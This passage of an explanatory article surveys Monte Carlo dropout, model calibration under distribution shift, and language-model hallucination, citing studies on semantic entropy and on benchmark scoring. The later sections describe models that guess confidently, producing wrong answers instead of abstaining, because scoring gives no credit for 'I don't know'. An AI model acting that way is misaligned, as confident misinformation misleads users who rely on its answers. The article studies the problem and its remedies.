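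That warning is a little too strong for larger networks, because their weights can adjust. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 10% and 20% began with different amounts of uncertainty but ended training with almost the same amount. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) still accepted in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed rate was a flaw. A network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and if the weights are too small it no longer fits the data.

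They solved this by learning the dropout rate during training. Training adjusts parameters in small steps, which doesn't work directly through an on-or-off choice, so they replaced each choice with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1. They also added a term to the loss that pushes the rate toward 50%, and this push weakens as the amount of data grows. On artificial data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 50% with ten examples to between 20% and 40% with 10,000, and the model uncertainty fell too. This answers much of the objection, though Osband and colleagues noted that the method doesn't guarantee how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it gets to the exact posterior.

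### Is it really Bayesian?

Ghahramani and two Cambridge colleagues showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) that the KL divergence the method is supposed to minimise is undefined. This divergence compares dropout's distribution over the network's weights with a Gaussian prior, and it has no defined value when one distribution gives positive probability to something the other gives zero. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite number of exact weight settings, but the Gaussian prior spreads probability continuously, so any exact setting has zero probability under it.

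The 2016 paper had dealt with this by blurring each exact setting into a very narrow Gaussian. Gal's doctoral thesis instead rounded both distributions to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that, as the blur shrinks or the grid gets finer, both approaches lead to the same objective once a constant that grows without limit has been subtracted. The constant doesn't depend on the weights, so training proceeds exactly as before. But the new objective, which they called the quasi-KL divergence, is not a true measure of the difference between distributions, and they left open whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. (An earlier paper by the same three has the blunter title *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), but it concerns a different method, which multiplies by Gaussian noise instead of switching units off.)

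In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues went further and called the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a model with ten weights, for which dropout allows $2^{10}$, or 1,024, settings. None of these matched the setting that had generated the data, so the method gave the true setting a probability of zero.

A thousand samples from the exact posterior would almost certainly miss the true setting too, and their average could still predict well. The bigger problem is where the 1,024 settings lie. When dropout acts on individual weights, as in this example, it sets each weight to either zero or its learned value. It uses 0 and 5 for a weight that the data show is almost exactly 5, and it may use the same two values if the data allow anything from 4 to 6. The resulting spread can therefore have little to do with what the data leave unsettled.

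Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. In that model, each weight is absent with a fixed probability, and training finds a single best value for each weight when it is present. The passes then average over which weights are absent, but not over the values the remaining weights might have.

A method needn't be Bayesian to give useful probabilities, but averaging over dropout masks may help for a simpler reason. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* tested word prediction on a standard collection of English text, measuring perplexity, for which lower is better. Averaging reduced perplexity from 58.6 to 56.5. Leaving dropout off and instead adjusting a single number to make all the probabilities less extreme reduced it from 58.6 to 56.0. Much of the gain from averaging seems to have come from making the predictions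 less confident overall, which doesn't require identifying the doubtful ones.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested whether the spread widens where data are missing. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant and was sometimes lower where there were no data. Its spread also didn't increase in an unsampled region of a two-dimensional problem with 10,000 training points, even though the network made large errors there.

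This seems to conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, where the band did widen. A possible explanation comes from the one-weight network, whose standard deviation, $3|x|$, depends on the size of the input and not on where the data are. The spread grows as $x$ moves away from zero, which looks right when a network extrapolates beyond its data, but it is zero at $x=0$ even if the nearest data point is far away.

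Djupskås and colleagues got a more sensible pattern by combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts, but this took much more computation. They used small networks and artificial problems, and they advise caution and further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

Scientists still use Monte Carlo dropout because it is easy to add and takes little computation, as *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) notes. That paper tested a range of dropout rates, found that accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5% because it gave the most accurate classifications, which doesn't ensure that it gives the right amount of uncertainty. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the method to separate real astronomical detections from false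 ones, and measures the model's uncertainty by the variance across passes.

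## Do the estimates hold up on unfamiliar inputs and in today's language models?

The 2016 paper scored Monte Carlo dropout mainly on test examples that resembled the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested it and several other methods on increasingly unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories, and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five intensities. Every classifier would make more mistakes on the damaged copies, so they checked whether its confidence fell to match.

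Their main measure of this was the expected calibration error. It sorts a model's predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

Here $B_s$ is one group of predictions, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model reports 90% confidence on half the images but is right on 80% of them, and reports 60% on the rest and is right on 60%, its error is 5 percentage points. A forecaster like Ana, who gives the same probability every day, can score zero. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which also penalises uninformative predictions. Lower scores are better on both measures.

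| Method | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, 75th percentile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.667 |

The percentiles are calculated across the damaged versions of the ImageNet test set. Temperature scaling uses familiar images with known answers to adjust a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starts.

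On ImageNet, dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better than the ordinary network's did, with less than half the median calibration error. But its Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the predicted probabilities, was slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, dropout beat the ordinary network on both measures. Ovadia and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

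The ensemble did best on most of the tests, which also included text and advertising data. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration on badly damaged images, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. But an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computation to train and ten times as much storage as the single network that dropout needs, though five networks gave most of the benefit. Dropout also did better than the ensemble on the most heavily altered advertising data.

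No method stayed reliable on every test. In the hardest one, the classifiers learned ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were then tested on a mixture of those and 60 new classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Do larger models do better?

Ghahramani and Gal both co-wrote *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later Google study led by Dustin Tran. It used ten types of task and 40 datasets to test the reliability of networks already trained on very large, general datasets. The study's own system, also called Plex, added an efficient ensemble, whose members share most of their weights, and a modified last layer. It used no dropout, though Monte Carlo dropout was the best of the methods compared at classifying toxic comments.

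Larger networks did better, and a single large one tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. Networks that fitted their original training data better were also more reliable overall, with a correlation of 0.98, though the correlation was only 0.76 for the uncertainty tasks alone. Plex roughly halved the calibration error on familiar images, where the error was already low, and cut it by about three percentage points on unfamiliar ones.

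Plex helped much less with recognising pictures that belonged to none of the categories it had learned. One test mixed ImageNet photographs with photographs of places. Tran and colleagues measured how often a network was less confident about a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture than about a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. The large network scored 82.8% without the additions and 83.1% with them.

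A test on eye scans comes closest to real use. The networks checked the scans for damage caused by diabetes and referred those with the most uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. If the uncertainty estimates are good, the remaining automatic diagnoses should become more accurate as more scans are referred. This happened on scans like those in the training data. But on scans from different equipment and a different group of patients, every network failed the test. Past certain referral rates, referring more scans could make the remaining diagnoses less accurate, because the networks gave too much confidence to their mistakes and too little to their correct answers.

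### Can better Bayesian inference make things worse?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a Bayesian network can do much worse than an ordinary one on unfamiliar inputs, even when it approximates the posterior more closely than Monte Carlo dropout does. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow procedure that draws weight settings from something close to the true posterior. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the resulting network was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, while the ordinary network was right 69% of the time.

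In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, recorded as 0. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, and zero times any weight is zero. The training data therefore provide no information about the weights on the corner pixels, so the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior.

Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, and noise in a new image raises 100 corner pixels from 0 to 1. Each setting of the weights drawn from the posterior then adds a different random amount to the unit's input, with a standard deviation of 10. Because the network isn't linear in its weights, the effects of these amounts on its output don't cancel on average. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes the unused weights to zero, so the resulting network ignores the corners.

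Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation that new inputs break. Bayes' rule works correctly here, but the usual prior is poorly suited to weights that the training data don't determine. A prior that kept those weights close to zero improved accuracy considerably, though the Bayesian network was still less accurate than the ordinary one on some images, such as those with altered contrast. The experiments used small networks because the procedure requires so much computation.

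Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because both build on ordinary training, which sets the unused weights to zero. Dropout's distance from the exact posterior, which critics consider a flaw, is an advantage here. The comparisons above measure only accuracy, though, and a Bayesian network that is right 44% of the time does less harm if it also reports low confidence.

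### Why isn't the next word's probability enough?

A language model is also a classifier of a sort. It gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

This is the probability of a particular string of words, and it can be far from the probability that the claim is true. A correct answer of 50 words, each with a probability of 98%, has a probability of only 36% as a whole. The same claim can also be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would write "Canberra" with probability 40%, "It's Canberra" with 30%, "The capital is Canberra" with 20% and "Sydney" with 10%. Its most probable answer has a probability of 40%, but the three answers that name Canberra add up to 90%.

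Even when a model's uncertainty is right, its output may not show it. If a model has learned nothing about a certain person's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. The software then draws one date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and prints it in a sentence that looks just like one about Einstein's birthday, which the model knows.

Gal returned to the problem with Farquhar, Kossen and Kuhn in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood. Their method has four steps:

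1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose its words at random according to their probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, $-\sum_C p(C)\log_2 p(C)$, where $p(C)$ is the probability of group $C$.

For the capital of Australia, the entropy of the four wordings is 1.85 bits, which suggests considerable doubt. Grouping them by meaning puts 90% of the probability on Canberra and 10% on Sydney, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the four answers had named four different cities, the entropy would have stayed at 1.85 bits.

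This resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but the randomness comes from the choice of words. The weights stay fixed, so it doesn't average over a posterior.

Two examples from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest where such a method would work and where it might not. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Three answers in three groups give an entropy of 1.58 bits, a clear warning. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Two groups can't give more than 1 bit. Repeated questions can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently, since the entropy would have been zero if it had said 2 every time.

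### Does the scoring reward guessing?

Kalai and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, and their paper has an explanation for why models invent birthdays at all. It starts with the base model, which has only learned to predict text. They show that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take any base model and use it as a judge, calling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Test the judge on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and call its error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}$. Then the share of false statements the model itself produces satisfies

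$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small, because each person has 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, and training to predict text keeps it small. If the facts follow no pattern and the model hasn't seen them, the judge is wrong half the time, and nearly everything the model asserts about them is false. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

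The inequality implies that a model which never hallucinates must be badly calibrated. Calibration here means that the model writes a given text about as often as that text occurs, so the result does not directly contradict Ghahramani. A model that says "I don't know" instead of picking one of 365 dates is worse calibrated by that standard, even though its answer is more informative to the user.

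Developers train base models further, partly to stop them from inventing things, so the inequality doesn't explain why finished models still do it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

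Their remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right is worth more than silence when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>t$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, for instance, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. As with the braking car, the model has to supply a probability to compare with a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

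Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is a later version of the work and appeared in *Nature*. They also tested a simple consistency check, related to semantic entropy but cruder, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores they report.

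| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, so the models' answers did contain usable information about their own reliability. It also lowered every model's accuracy, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. (The test was not a fair contest between the models, since nobody adjusted their settings or equalised their costs.)

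Without the check, the models used that information poorly. When the instructions set the penalty for an error at 3 or 9 points, all four finished with negative scores, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. These figures describe models from late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced all four.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious model. It doesn't show that benchmarks cause models to guess, or that changing the benchmarks would change how companies train models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about training. It rewarded models for saying "I don't know" and found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

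Outside a test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how much harm an error would do, so the model has to estimate this. Somebody also has to deal with the questions it doesn't answer. With the consistency check, the four models left 30% to 49% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. A user who can look those up is better off than one with a confident wrong answer. But a user who keeps asking until the model answers, or a program that treats a missing answer as a "no", may be no safer than before.
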